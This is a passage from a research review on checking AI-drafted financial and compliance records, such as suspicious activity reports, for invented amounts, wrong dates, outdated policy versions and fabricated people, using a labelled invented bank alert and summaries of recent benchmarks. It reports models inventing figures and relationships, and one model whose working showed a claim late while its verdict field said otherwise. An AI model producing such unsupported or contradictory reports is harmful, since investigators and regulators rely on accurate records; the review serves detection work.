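Many of the invented amounts recurred across summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the summaries by the model trained on financial writing, and "USD 1011 million" in half of those by the model with the extra training. One source text gave data centre revenue growth of 142% but no dollar amounts. The original model repeated the percentage correctly, but the model trained on financial writing reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and an operating cash flow of USD 1038 million.

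Li and Liu's experiment does not quite support their conclusion that arithmetic training makes invention worse. The version trained on arithmetic exercises also received the questions and answers, so either could be responsible. The increase in its overt rate came entirely from texts that contained amounts, where the rate was 91.7%, compared with 69.2% for the version trained only on financial writing. On texts without amounts, its rate was slightly lower, at 90.0% compared with 96.7%. The evidence that fine-tuning itself caused the problem is much stronger, at least for this model. Larger models and better training examples could give very different results.

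The programs that detect the three levels also make errors. Two people checked 200 of the summaries, and Li and Liu compared the program's labels with those on which both people agreed. The program missed one of 88 overt inventions, but 34 of 73 covert-explicit ones and 16 of 35 covert-implicit ones, so the rates for the last two levels are unreliable. The original model's high covert-implicit rate comes mostly from false alarms, such as when the model repeated a phrase like "remained stable" from the source. Most of the overt errors attributed to that model were also false alarms, because the program flagged dollar amounts that the model had copied correctly.

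In a bank's records, a check that looks only for dollar signs would skip "47,500 in cash". Li and Liu also recommend treating any amount that appears in more than 10% of unrelated outputs as a warning. This check would need some adjustment for SARs, where $10,000 appears often for good reason. But the same unexplained total in several customers' records would be a strong sign that the model had learned it in training.

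### Comparing repeated runs

A model can give different values for the same request. Vaidya, Patwardhan and Kundu (2025), in *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?*, measured this for password rules, which many organisations have to justify to auditors. They gave models a written policy and asked for a configuration file that tells a Linux computer which passwords to accept. Each model produced five files per policy, and a program compared every pair of files setting by setting.

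The program compares how the files would behave, not just their text. If a file omits the minimum password length, the computer defaults to eight characters, so the program treats that file as equal to one that specifies eight. Drafts of a bank record need similar treatment because "$47,500" and "47,500 US dollars" are the same total.

Vaidya and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a policy that does not specify how often users must change their passwords. A model might write 90 days in one file and 180 in the next, and an organisation that used both files would enforce different rules on different computers. Here the disagreement is a sign that the evidence is missing, so another run would not settle the question. The model should report that the policy gives no value.

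Agreement between runs is weaker evidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake. In the experiment, the old open model Bloom returned a blank file every time, so it scored 100% for consistency. Among the other models, Cohere's was the most consistent on real settings but also invented the most settings. For one policy, three of its five files left out equals signs, which would have stopped the computer from enforcing the policy.

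The models in this study are old, so their scores are little help in choosing a model today. The method is still useful for finding random errors. If one draft in five gave the cash total as $54,700 and the others gave $47,500, the disagreement would alert a reviewer. But if the model relied on version 2 of TM-4 every time, all five drafts would contain the same wrong threshold, and only a comparison with version 3 would expose it.

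## How are wrong dates, wrong order and outdated rules detected?

A draft that relies on version 2 of TM-4 may copy every number correctly and still apply an outdated rule. A checker has to establish separately whether each date is right, whether the events are in the right order, and whether the rule was in force when the events took place, because a sentence can fail one of these checks and pass the other two.

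| Check | Faulty sentence | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Date | "A deposit of $9,800 arrived on 5 March" | T3 arrived on 6 March; 5 March is the date of T2 |
| Order | "The deposits followed the wire" | The wire left the day after the last deposit |
| Version in force | "TM-4 requires four deposits within 7 days" | Version 3, in force since 1 January, requires three within 14 days |

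### Checking a date

As with amounts, each date has to match the event it describes, not just appear somewhere in the evidence. *DeepFaith* (2026), a system for writing reports on cyberattacks, calculates its time score as the share of events whose timestamp appears in a list of key timestamps. A draft that swapped the dates of T1 and the wire would get a perfect score by that formula, because 3 March and 13 March are both in the bundle.

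A draft can take the wrong date from the right document. K2, a note dated 20 January, records the sale of the restaurant but not the date of the sale. Suppose a draft says, "The deposits began six weeks after the sale." The arithmetic is correct, since the deposits began on 3 March, exactly six weeks after 20 January, but the draft has counted from the date of the note.

*Time as Structure* (Zhyrko, Verberne and Han, 2026), a paper on calculating deadlines for UK employment claims, also found that the main difficulty was choosing the event to count from. The basic deadline is three months less one day after an event such as a dismissal, and a period of conciliation can extend it. In the paper's system, a language model extracts the dates and a program calculates the deadline. When people supplied the facts, the program reproduced six of seven tribunal rulings and both deadlines the judges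 had stated. The seventh judgment did not give the conciliation dates.

Without the program, GPT-5.4 got three of six deadlines exactly right. In two of its seven responses, its working showed that the claim was late, but it marked the claim as in time in the verdict field. A checker that read only that field would have missed the contradiction.

For a larger test, Zhyrko and colleagues created 427 variants by moving the starting dates in the judgments. On the variants that a small model answered both with and without the program, it was right 90.2% of the time with the program and 61.2% without it. But with the program, the model declined to answer a third of the variants. If those count as errors, it scored 60.4%, slightly below the 64.6% it scored alone. All the variants come from only seven rows of case data. The same program also produced the answer key, so the test could not reveal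 any misreading of the law built into the program.

### Comparing every pair of events

Suppose the deposits came first, but a draft reads, "A $45,000 wire left the account, and five cash deposits totalling $47,500 followed." The checks for numbers would pass it because every amount is right, but the reversed order makes the cash seem to refill the account instead of passing through it.

To score the order, a program can compare every pair of events. The alert has six events, the five deposits and the wire, which make 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 pairs. If a draft lists the deposits in the right order but puts the wire first, it reverses the five pairs that include the wire. The other ten are right. Kendall's tau summarises the result as the number of correct pairs minus the number of reversed pairs, divided by the total:

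(10 − 5) ÷ 15 = 0.33

The score is 1 for a perfect order and −1 for a complete reversal, and random orders average zero.

| Order in the draft | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, T2, T3, T4, T5, T6 | 15 | 0 | 1.00 |
| T1, T3, T2, T4, T5, T6 | 14 | 1 | 0.87 |
| T1, T2, T3, T4, T6, T5 | 14 | 1 | 0.87 |
| T6, T1, T2, T3, T4, T5 | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |

Tau gives every pair the same weight, which can hide a serious error. Swapping T2 and T3 hardly matters to an investigator. Moving the wire ahead of T5 also reverses only one pair, but the record would then show that only $37,900 of the cash had arrived when $45,000 left, so at least $7,100 must have come from somewhere else. A bank could reasonably score the pairs that include the wire separately.

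The score also depends on how the program treats pairs that the draft leaves unordered. The sentence about the wire and the "five cash deposits" does not give the order of the deposits. If the program counts only the five pairs that the sentence does order, all of which are wrong, tau is −1 instead of 0.33. If two events happened on the same day and the evidence gives no times, the program should leave that pair out, because there is no correct order to compare with.

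Finally, the program must work out the order of events that the draft describes, which may differ from the order in which it mentions them. "A $45,000 wire left on 13 March, after five cash deposits" is correct even though it mentions the wire first. The *DeepFaith* formula requires each event in the report to be no earlier than the one mentioned before it, so it would reject this sentence if applied literally.

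### How well do models keep events in order?

Model-written financial text sometimes puts events in the wrong order. In *AI Analyst* (2025), an evaluation of automatically written market reports, human reviewers found descriptions of a peak in mid-December 2023 "followed by" a decline in late September and early October.

Models now order events very accurately when each event has a clear date. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about time in Chinese law. One task was to order four events from a civil case, all at least one day apart, and GPT-5.4 got the whole order right in 98.4% of 500 questions. An older test, *LexTime* (Barale, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), had 512 yes-or-no questions about pairs of events in US employment complaints. The best result was about 78% correct, compared with 50% for guessing, but the models dated from 2024 or earlier.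 Events in subordinate clauses were more common among the errors.

Stories with few dates are much harder. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) wrote 360 passages, only 22 of which mention a year or a day of the month. Five models had to classify every pair of events using 13 relations, such as "before", "during" and "overlaps". The best model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, got 45.2% of pairs right, less than the 60.7% it would have scored by answering "before" every time.

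Most of that gap came from formatting. The models had to write large grids of symbols, and one missing symbol made a whole row unusable. DeepSeek was right on 75.3% of the pairs it answered in a usable form, compared with 59.4% for always answering "before". Its accuracy on those pairs fell from 82.3% for passages with 8 to 15 events to 68.6% for those with more than 40. The models failed most often on flashbacks, where the text mentions the later event first.

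A list of dated transactions is closer to the Chinese civil cases, so a current model should usually order it correctly. Account notes and interview records can be more like the stories. No published study appears to score the order of events in suspicious activity reports or other compliance records. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes a system that drafts such reports and checks them for coherence and regulatory accuracy, but neither check scores the order of events. Torres and colleagues count errors of time order but combine them with wrong amounts and thresholds in one rate.

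### Following a company across reporting periods

A number can also be accurate but come from the wrong year. *Fin-RATE* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this error using filings that 43 companies made to the US securities regulator between 2020 and 2025. It has 2,500 questions on each of three topics: details in one passage, differences between companies, and changes at one company over time. A language model generated the questions, two models screened them, and people checked the ones that passed. In the main test, each of the 17 models received the passages it needed to answer.

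| | One passage | Comparing companies | Tracking one company over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.4% | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 43.0% | 43.6% | 43.5% |
| Average of 17 models | 28.8% | 10.1% | 14.4% |

Average accuracy fell by 14.35 percentage points for questions about change over time and by 18.6 points for comparisons between companies. The study's abstract swaps these two figures. GPT-5's accuracy did not fall, so the drop reflects the weaker models in the test. All 17 models tested are now old.

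In one example, a model recalled two shares of revenue correctly but swapped their years. The share fell from 70% in 2022 to 65% in 2023, but the model reported a rise. Errors of this kind were a small part of those on questions about change over time. Time mismatches made up 5.0% and invented trends 8.4%. The largest reported group, 35.4%, came from misunderstanding the question, often by summarising each year instead of describing the change. Accurate but incomplete answers did not count as correct. Of GPT-5's 2,500 answers to these questions, 791 were accurate but incomplete and 592 contained errors or contradictions.

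The models did far worse when they depended on a search. On a sample of 500 questions about change over time, the best combination of model and search method scored 18.8%. Keyword search found passages from the right year 94.3% of the time, while search by similarity of meaning did so 74.7% of the time. Passages from successive annual reports tend to read alike, but a keyword search can match the year.

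### Which version of the rule applied?

The same problem arises with policies. Two versions of TM-4 read almost the same but lead to different decisions. Version 3 requires a review of the invented alert, while version 2 would let the bank close it because no seven-day period contains four deposits.

To check a draft, a program needs the dates when each version took effect and stopped applying. It then selects the version that was in force on the relevant date, which for the alert is normally the date of the deposits. If the bank issued version 4 in June and drafted the record in July, version 3 would still determine whether the deposits had required a review in March.

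Transition rules can complicate this. Suppose version 3 had taken effect on 10 March, between the third and fourth deposits. If it counted only deposits made from that day on, the total would be two, which is too few for a review. If it also counted earlier deposits, the total would be five. A program can determine the correct total only if the policy specifies which deposits count.

Tax law often ties a rule to something other than the date of a transaction. One question in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (2026), a test on French tax law, concerns the corporate tax rate for financial years that opened on or after 1 January 2018. A correct answer must give the article and the exact rate, 33.333%. The scoring program also checks that the system retrieved the version of the article that applied, because a system could answer correctly from memory while using the wrong text as its source.

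### What an outdated text costs

A model can cite the correct section of a law but apply the wrong version of it. In a 2014 Thai case, a woman had died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The law at the time did not include siblings among the heirs, but a 2015 amendment added them. A model using the amended text awarded the sister the money, citing the same section as the court.

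Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured this effect by giving 13 open models the sections the court had relied on, either as they stood on the day of the decision or as they stand now. The current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points out of 10 on questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule, and by 0.79 points where the legislature had repealed the law. It made no difference where only the wording had changed. On the questions with changed rules, the citation score fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

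A small edit can change a rule. In one bankruptcy provision, replacing "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115" removed a buyer's protection under Section 114. How similar two versions look is therefore a poor guide to whether the difference matters.

The researchers also examined 53 legal benchmarks and concluded that none grades a model on the version of the law. That seems slightly too strong, because one of the 53, by Li and colleagues, asks models to name the version in force on a given date. Without access to the law, GPT-5.4 named it correctly for 60.0% of questions, and the best result was 60.6%. On average, 85% of the errors had the right law but a wrong or missing version label. A bank should therefore take version numbers from its own register, not from the model's memory.

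### Retrieving by date

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tested whether restricting a search by date solves the problem. Its 312 questions concern German laws whose amendments change the answer. In one, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law at the time capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, while the current cap of €1.5 million would cover the whole loss.

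The system extracts the date of the facts from the question and discards every version of the law that was not in force then. The model then picks the sections it needs from the law's table of contents and answers from their text. The results table shows the share of answers to which a model grader gave full marks for applying the right version.

| Questions | Model | Memory | Web search | Retrieval by date |
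|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law amended after the model's training | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 5.2% | 55.7% | 71.3% |
| Older version applies | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.0% | 62.8% | 68.1% |
| Older version applies, several provisions | Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.5% | 58.3% | 66.7% |

Web search came fairly close for Opus, but the models' conclusions with it were clearly less accurate for facts before late 2014 than for later ones. Search engines probably favour current texts. Scoring only the conclusion would have hidden many errors. GPT-5.1, answering from memory, reached the right conclusion on 40% of the questions about recent amendments, but none of its answers got full marks for reasoning. Many of the questions are yes-or-no, so a model can be right by luck.

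Prior and colleagues had no separate category for transition periods. Their questions include the date of the facts, but a bank's evidence bundle contains many dates, and a program that picked the wrong one could discard the right policy. For the invented alert, picking any date before 1 January 2026 would exclude version 3.

The search also needs an up-to-date record of which documents have been replaced. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (2026) explains that information about a replacement often reaches a system only after the old document has been stored. A label written into the old text when the document is stored therefore cannot include the new version, so the bank has to update the old version's end date whenever it issues a new version.

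No published study appears to report how often AI-written compliance records apply an outdated internal policy. The policy hallucination rate that Torres and colleagues use would miss this error if the policy collection still held version 2 of TM-4, because a draft that quoted that version accurately would match the collection.

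## How are people and facts that the evidence does not contain detected?

An amount, date or rule in a draft usually has a counterpart in the evidence that a program can compare it with. An invented person has none. To reject the phrase "to his brother" in the faulty draft about the restaurant owner, a checker has to establish that nothing in the evidence bundle says who received the wire. Most methods take four steps:

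1. Split the draft into single claims.
2. Extract the people, organisations and relationships in each claim.
3. Match them to the evidence, allowing for different forms of the same name.
4. Test whether the matching evidence supports the whole claim.

### Splitting the draft

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives a language model detailed instructions for splitting sentences. The model first determines whether a sentence contains anything that can be checked. It then rewrites the sentence to make sense on its own, identifies the relationships in it and splits it. *DecMetrics* (2025) also filters out content such as hypothetical examples, because counting it as unsupported would unfairly penalise a model.

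The first sentence of the faulty draft reads, "The restaurant owner's five deposits total $54,700 and followed a $45,000 wire to his brother." It contains at least six claims.

| Claim | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The customer owns a restaurant | K1, K2 | The evidence conflicts |
| The customer made five deposits | T1 to T5 | Supported |
| The deposits total $54,700 | T1 to T5 | Contradicted |
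| A $45,000 wire left the account | T6 | Supported |
| The deposits followed the wire | T1 to T6 | Contradicted |
| The customer's brother received the wire | T6 | No evidence |

A checker that judged the whole sentence could only reject it, while this list shows a reviewer what to keep and what to fix. But the rewriting step can hide a small error. Changing "his brother" to "the customer's brother" removes the word "his", which was also unsupported because nothing in the bundle shows that the customer is a man.

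*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results when each claim came with its own evidence and the verdicts on the single claims were reliable. Otherwise, splitting could leave results unchanged or make them worse. For the claim about the brother, the checker should therefore receive T6, not just a summary of the case.

### Matching names

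Names often take different forms in different documents. A bank statement might print "REYES, DANIEL" where a customer file has "Daniel Reyes". Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compare each name, number or noun phrase in an answer with the most relevant passage of the evidence. Their program calculates three scores:

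- **Identity** is 1 if the passage contains the exact phrase. Otherwise it is a value from 0 to 1 that depends on how many words the two share, in any order.
- **Meaning** compares numerical representations of the phrase and the passage, which can catch a paraphrase.
- **Consistency** is the count of numbers that appear in both, divided by the count of different numbers that appear in either.

The program combines the scores, with weights that depend on the type of phrase, and subtracts a penalty if it finds a conflict. Word overlap would match the two forms of Reyes's name, but it would not connect a person with a company whose name shares no words with the person's, so a bank would have to supply a list of such aliases.

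A phrase can match a passage by accident, so the program also repeats the scoring after small changes, such as stripping punctuation or removing the best-matching passage. This check relies on true statements keeping most of their support, which is risky for a bank record, where a fact often has only one source. If the program removed T6, the correct claim that a $45,000 wire left the account would lose its support.

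The program also handles pronouns crudely. It links each one to the most recent non-pronoun entity, so in the faulty draft it could link "his" to the wire.

Jia and colleagues used these scores to train a model that marks unsupported names. On answers from Llama 2 13B, an old model, the method ranked a random hallucinated answer as riskier than a random correct one about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

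### A real person in a false role

Suppose the bundle had an eleventh item, K3, which listed the customer's brother, Daniel Reyes, as an emergency contact. A draft saying the wire went "to his brother, Daniel Reyes" would then pass a test of names, with an identity score of 1. But T6 still lists no recipient, so the claim about the wire would be as unsupported as before, and arguably more harmful because it names a real person in a report to the government.

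*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) calls this kind of error misattribution, where a draft transfers an attribute, relationship or event from one entity to another. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) explains that it is hard to catch because, if both entities are real and only the relationship is false, there is no invented name to detect. The study's detectors checked for invented names, dates and citations while a model was writing. Even for these, the best detectors found only about 70% in long texts, with 10% of the sound material wrongly flagged.

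Published rates of "hallucinated entities" can mix the two problems. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* counts an entity if it appears in any false claim, so Reyes would count even though he exists. Rates by that measure were especially high for numbers and dates and also notable for people, but the rate for people is not the share of people whom the models invented.

A checker can extract relationships as well as names. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental health chatbots, includes one prompt that extracts relationships and another that checks whether each is plausible. A wire to a brother is plausible, so it would probably pass. In a regulated record, the checker must instead confirm that a document states the relationship. This is simple for a wire, because a program can read the recipient field of T6 and reject any named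 recipient if the field is empty.

### Inferences that should pass

Strict matching also rejects statements that a careful reader would accept. No document in the bundle mentions "the buyer of the restaurant", but K2 records a sale, and every sale has a buyer. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for details that a summary infers from the context but the source never states.

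Such inferences vary in strength. If K2 is right, the restaurant must have had a buyer. The customer probably no longer has any stake in the business. It is only a guess that the buyer paid in cash, and the bundle contains no hint of a brother.

A bank could reasonably accept statements that must be true if the evidence is true. It could also allow likely inferences if the draft labels them as inferences and cites their basis, and reject everything else. A program that only searches for matching words cannot make these distinctions, so this step needs a language model or a person.

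### How often do drafts add unsupported facts?

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, checked reports on the contents of two mobile phones, a type of record that may be used in court. Gemini, Llama and Qwen each wrote one report per phone from a fixed set of evidence. The researchers split the six reports into 612 claims, labelled each against human-reviewed evidence, then rechecked the labels and settled disagreements.

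They found 163 unsupported claims, or 27% of the total, but only four that contradicted the evidence. A checker that looked only for contradictions would have missed nearly all the problems.

For one phone, a deliberate stress test, the models received 65 technical records, but the rules did not allow them to report any as a forensic finding. The models still wrote 65 claims in total, 38 of which were unsupported. A model that has to name the recipient of the wire in T6 is in a similar position, although this test was artificial and each model had only one attempt.

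On the other phone, every model included all 27 facts that a good report should contain. But Gemini gave 168 of the 189 citations it needed, Qwen 145 of 189 and Llama none of 135. Torres and colleagues define the unsupported assertion rate using only cited evidence, so even Llama's correct facts would count as unsupported.

### Ten kinds of error in financial summaries

In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the US bank BNY sort errors in summaries of financial texts into ten categories. The examples below use the invented bank alert, except the one on qualifiers, which needs a source with cautious wording.

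| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | Gives a fact to the wrong person or organisation | "The buyer of the restaurant made five cash deposits" |
| Numerical error | Gets a number, percentage or date wrong | "The deposits total $54,700" |
| Negation flip | Reverses or drops a "not" | "The evidence identifies the recipient" |
| Temporal confusion | Gets the date or order of events wrong | "The deposits followed the wire" |
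| Causal fabrication | Invents a cause | "The customer sent the wire because the restaurant had been sold" |
| Unsupported inference | Draws a conclusion beyond the text | "The deposits show an intent to avoid a report" |
| Detail fabrication | Invents a specific detail | "A wire to his brother" |
| Merging claims | Fuses separate statements into a false one | "The customer deposited the proceeds of the restaurant sale" |
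| Omission of qualifiers | Makes a tentative statement definite | "The customer is moving abroad", from a note that says "may move abroad" |
| Over-generalisation | Broadens a narrow statement | "TM-4 requires a review of all cash deposits" |

Only detail fabrication necessarily brings in something new. In many of the other cases, every name in the sentence can be real.

The researchers had a language model write 200 fictional financial texts, most of them designed to provoke one of these errors. Texts meant to provoke detail fabrication leave gaps that a summary might fill in, such as "a major US bank" or "an undisclosed sum". T6 has the same kind of gap. Texts meant to provoke an entity swap place several similar names close together and mix their figures.

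Pawar and colleagues then tested 13 automated methods for spotting the faulty summaries without seeing the source. The methods use signs of uncertainty, such as words to which the model gave a low probability or differences between ten answers to the same request. A model grader had already labelled each summary as faulty or sound by comparing it with the source. The table shows the chance that the best method for each model ranked a random faulty summary as more likely to be faulty than a random sound one.

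| Model that wrote the summaries | Best of 13 methods |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, first run | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, second run | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% |

Most of these results are barely better than guessing. The method that scored 61% in the first run with GPT-4.1 mini scored 31% in the second, so it ranked sound summaries as riskier than faulty ones. Picking the best of 13 methods after the fact also inflates the results.

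In 99% of the faulty cases, the program treated all ten summaries as having the same meaning. The model may not have repeated the same error ten times, because the program compared whole summaries and grouped those that were similar enough. Two long summaries that differed in a single name could easily count as the same. A bank that compares repeated drafts should compare the names and roles in them one by one.

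### Matching the check to the claim

Access to the source makes detection much easier. *FinGround* describes a system that checks answers about company filings, using a different method for each of six types of claim. F1 combines precision and recall, as it does for citations, but here it measures how accurately the system flags wrong claims.

| Claim type | Example | Problem | Check | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
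| Numerical | "Total revenue was $42.3 billion" | It was $38.7 billion | Compare with the table cell | 88.1% |
| Temporal | "Revenue declined in Q3 2024" | It declined in Q2 | Extract and compare the period | 92.3% |
| Entity-attribute | "The CFO is Jane Smith" | She is the COO | Match the name and the role | 95.6% |
| Comparative | "Revenue grew 15% year-over-year" | It grew 8% | Recalculate the change | 89.7% |
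| Regulatory | "Per SEC Rule 10b-5 requirements" | Fabricated reference | Look up the rule | 91.8% |
| Computational | "Gross margin was 62.4%" | It was 58.1% | Rebuild the formula | 90.2% |

The regulatory example, Rule 10b-5, is an odd choice because it is a real US rule on securities fraud that a lookup would find. The entity-attribute check directly addresses the problem of false roles and has the highest score. But company filings usually list executives by title, so the check may work less well on account notes.

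The system retrieves text and tables from the filings. It then splits the answer into claims, finds evidence for each and labels the claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For a calculated figure, it picks one of 47 formulas, takes the inputs from the tables and accepts a result within 0.5%. It would accept a total of $47,700 for the five deposits. Finally, it searches again where necessary and rewrites the claims that failed, citing the paragraph or table cell.

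*FinGround* would label the claim about the brother unverifiable, which it treats as a failure. Searching the bundle further could not turn up support for the claim, so the right correction is to delete the mention of the brother or state that the recipient is unknown. The system has a mode intended for high-stakes regulatory work that removes failed claims without replacing them.

The main detection test used 1,200 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which three financial experts had labelled the claims. The system found 90.2% of the hallucinated claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were hallucinated. Its F1 was 91.4%, compared with 79.1% for the best of five existing methods. It scored lower on answers from other models, at about 88%.

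The full system also lowered the share of claims that were contradicted or unverifiable.

| Test | GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | Full system | Change in answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 18.6% | 3.6% | +1.7 points |
| TAT-QA | 15.2% | 3.8% | +1.2 points |
| FinanceBench | 22.4% | 4.9% | +2.7 points |

Better retrieval explains part of the improvement. GPT-4o's rate on FinQA fell from 18.6% to 11.3% when it received the same retrieved evidence, so the checking and rewriting account for the further drop to 3.6%.

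Answers became only slightly more accurate, even though far fewer claims failed. Deleting failed claims gave exactly the same hallucination rates as rewriting them, but lowered accuracy by about 5 to 10 points. Rewriting therefore seems to preserve useful answers without removing more errors. The identical rates are surprising because, in a separate check, 4.1% of the rewritten claims contained a new error.

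### What the system misses and wrongly flags

The largest group of missed errors, 38%, involved numbers close to the correct value. Another 29% required a chain of facts, but the system had retrieved only part of it, and 19% depended on a time period that the text did not state.

In a separate test of 50 invented values within 5% of the true one, recall (the share of errors found) fell to 71.4%, with a margin of error of about six points. In the invented alert, such a near miss would be a total of $48,500 instead of $47,500. Because 71.4% of 50 is not a whole number, the recall figure may be an average or come from a smaller group. A stricter numerical tolerance caught 89% of the near misses but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 points. *FinGround* recommends that people check every number if a small error would matter, as it normally would in a bank record.

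Cautious wording such as "may" or "approximately" caused 52% of the false alarms. Another 31% came from restated figures, where a filing gives both an original and a revised number. False alarms from cautious wording could be a particular problem for suspicious activity reports, which often need such wording because they deal with suspicion.

In a four-week pilot, 24 analysts at one financial firm used the system for 1,847 queries. They noticed 27 errors that it had missed, 56% of which involved calculations. The reported miss rate is 3.8%, but 27 is only 1.5% of the queries, so the reported rate must use a different total. Neither figure includes errors that the analysts also missed. The analysts most valued the system's explanations of specific conflicts, such as "Source says $4.2B but answer says $4.8B".

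### Tying suspicious activity reports to evidence

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) are a harder problem than questions about company filings because the relevant facts are spread across transactions, notes and customer files. *Co-Investigator AI* describes a first attempt that gave case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. On complex cases, the models invented interactions and transactions even when told not to add information. Checking and correcting the drafts cancelled out the time saved.

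Their system instead divides the work among several specialised programs and models. One compares the amounts, date ranges, places and customer identities in a draft with the original data, and passes discrepancies to an investigator. This could catch a wrong customer name, but it is unclear from the description whether it would catch an added person, such as the brother, who has no entry in the data.

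The system can also add news reports and sanctions lists to a draft. A bank would need to save each of these as evidence with its own identifier. Otherwise, even a true statement drawn from them would have no source in the bundle.

Six investigators rated the drafts. The reported 70% for narrative completeness is an average score of 3.52 out of 5, not a share of correct statements. The evaluation doesn't report a rate of unsupported claims or compare drafts produced with and without the validation step, so it doesn't show whether the step reduces invented content.

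Uddin (2026), in *SCAFDS*, does report a number. The system estimates fraud risk at banks and uses GPT-4o to draft SARs. It links each statement to a value that influenced the risk estimate:

- A statement about a transaction needs a feature among the 30% with the most influence.
- A statement about a relationship between two banks needs a score above 0.05 for how often fraud occurs at both.
- A statement about a pattern over time needs a period with a weight above 0.063.

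The system is supposed to suppress any statement that has no such link, which should make 100% of statements traceable, but Uddin reports only 60%. That figure is the average of 30%, 50% and 100% for the three kinds of link, and the thresholds largely determine these rates. The 30% reflects the choice of the top 30%. The 100% is also automatic if there are four time periods, as the discussion of the result assumes, because at least one of four weights that add up to 1 must be 0.25 or more. Uddin acknowledges that the rates are the same in every run by design.

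A link of this kind would not prove a statement true. For example, the size of the $45,000 wire could strongly influence a risk estimate, and a draft could link the words "to his brother" to that value even if the evidence mentions no brother. A more useful result is that 57.7% of the amounts, bank identifiers and dates in the generated reports matched the synthetic data, which is low for a document that goes to the government. The same model was not tested without the links, so their effect is unknown.

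Replacing the language model with fixed sentences does not fully solve the problem. The template in *KONTOGRAPH* that produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)" named nobody, and its number was correct because the list of payments was empty, so the sentence would have passed checks of both names and numbers. But it falsely implied that the alert rested on payments, and a checker would find that error only by treating the implication as a separate claim. The corrected wording states that the alert rests on an overall indicator, which does not identify any transaction and does not by itself identify conduct to report.

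## Does a field for "unknown" stop a model from inventing an answer?

In the invented bank alert, T6 does not name the recipient of the $45,000 wire, so the correct entry is "unknown". Torres and colleagues planned a field for such gaps but published no result for it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested the idea more directly by putting the same unanswerable questions to 13 models in different formats. An "unknown" option worked perfectly for one model and hardly at all for most of the small ones. One model invented more answers with the option than without it.

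### One question in three formats

The main test uses 40 synthetic social media posts. Each post comes with the number of likes and replies but not the text of the replies, and the model has to describe how people reacted. The model cannot determine this from the counts, so any definite description is invented.

In the first format, the model answers in a few sentences of prose. The second is a form in which every field accepts an escape value, such as "insufficient evidence" or null (the usual code for an empty field). The third is a form without escape values, so the model must pick a sentiment from a closed list, name several themes and give a representative reaction. The table shows how often each model invented a reaction.

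| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Form with required fields only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
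| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3.5 2B (each) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The format had the clearest effect on GPT-5.5, which invented a reaction in all 40 forms without escape values, in none of the forms with them, and in one of 40 prose answers.

Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination. Results from most of the other models support this only weakly, because nine of the 13 already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers. The prose rates are also less certain than the form rates, since a model graded the prose and a program scored the forms.

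Of the nine small open models, from Gemma 4 26B down, only Gemma used the escape values often, and it still invented a reaction in 60% of its answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with escape values than without them. When the form had only required fields, Haiku ignored the form in all 40 attempts and explained in prose why it could not fill it in. When the form had escape values, Haiku completed it more often and invented a reaction 58% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 also rejected the form with only required fields in 39 of 53 attempts. These refusals are honest, but software that expects a completed form will usually treat them as failures.

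The models could ignore the form because it was only part of the instructions. Usman therefore reran the test on five of the open models with software that blocks any output that does not fit the form. These models invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of cases without escape values and in every case with them. In about 200 runs with escape values, they used one 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy, but never for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. Usman infers that the models detect the option but avoid it where using it would mean giving up an answer. Controversy may instead be harder to guess from a count of likes, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

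### Why closed lists are the worst case

A second test used 20 customer support tickets. Each included details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented nothing when it wrote prose or when the form offered escape values, but it invented something in every form that had only required fields. What it invented depended on the kind of field.

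| Required field | Kind of field | Invented by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
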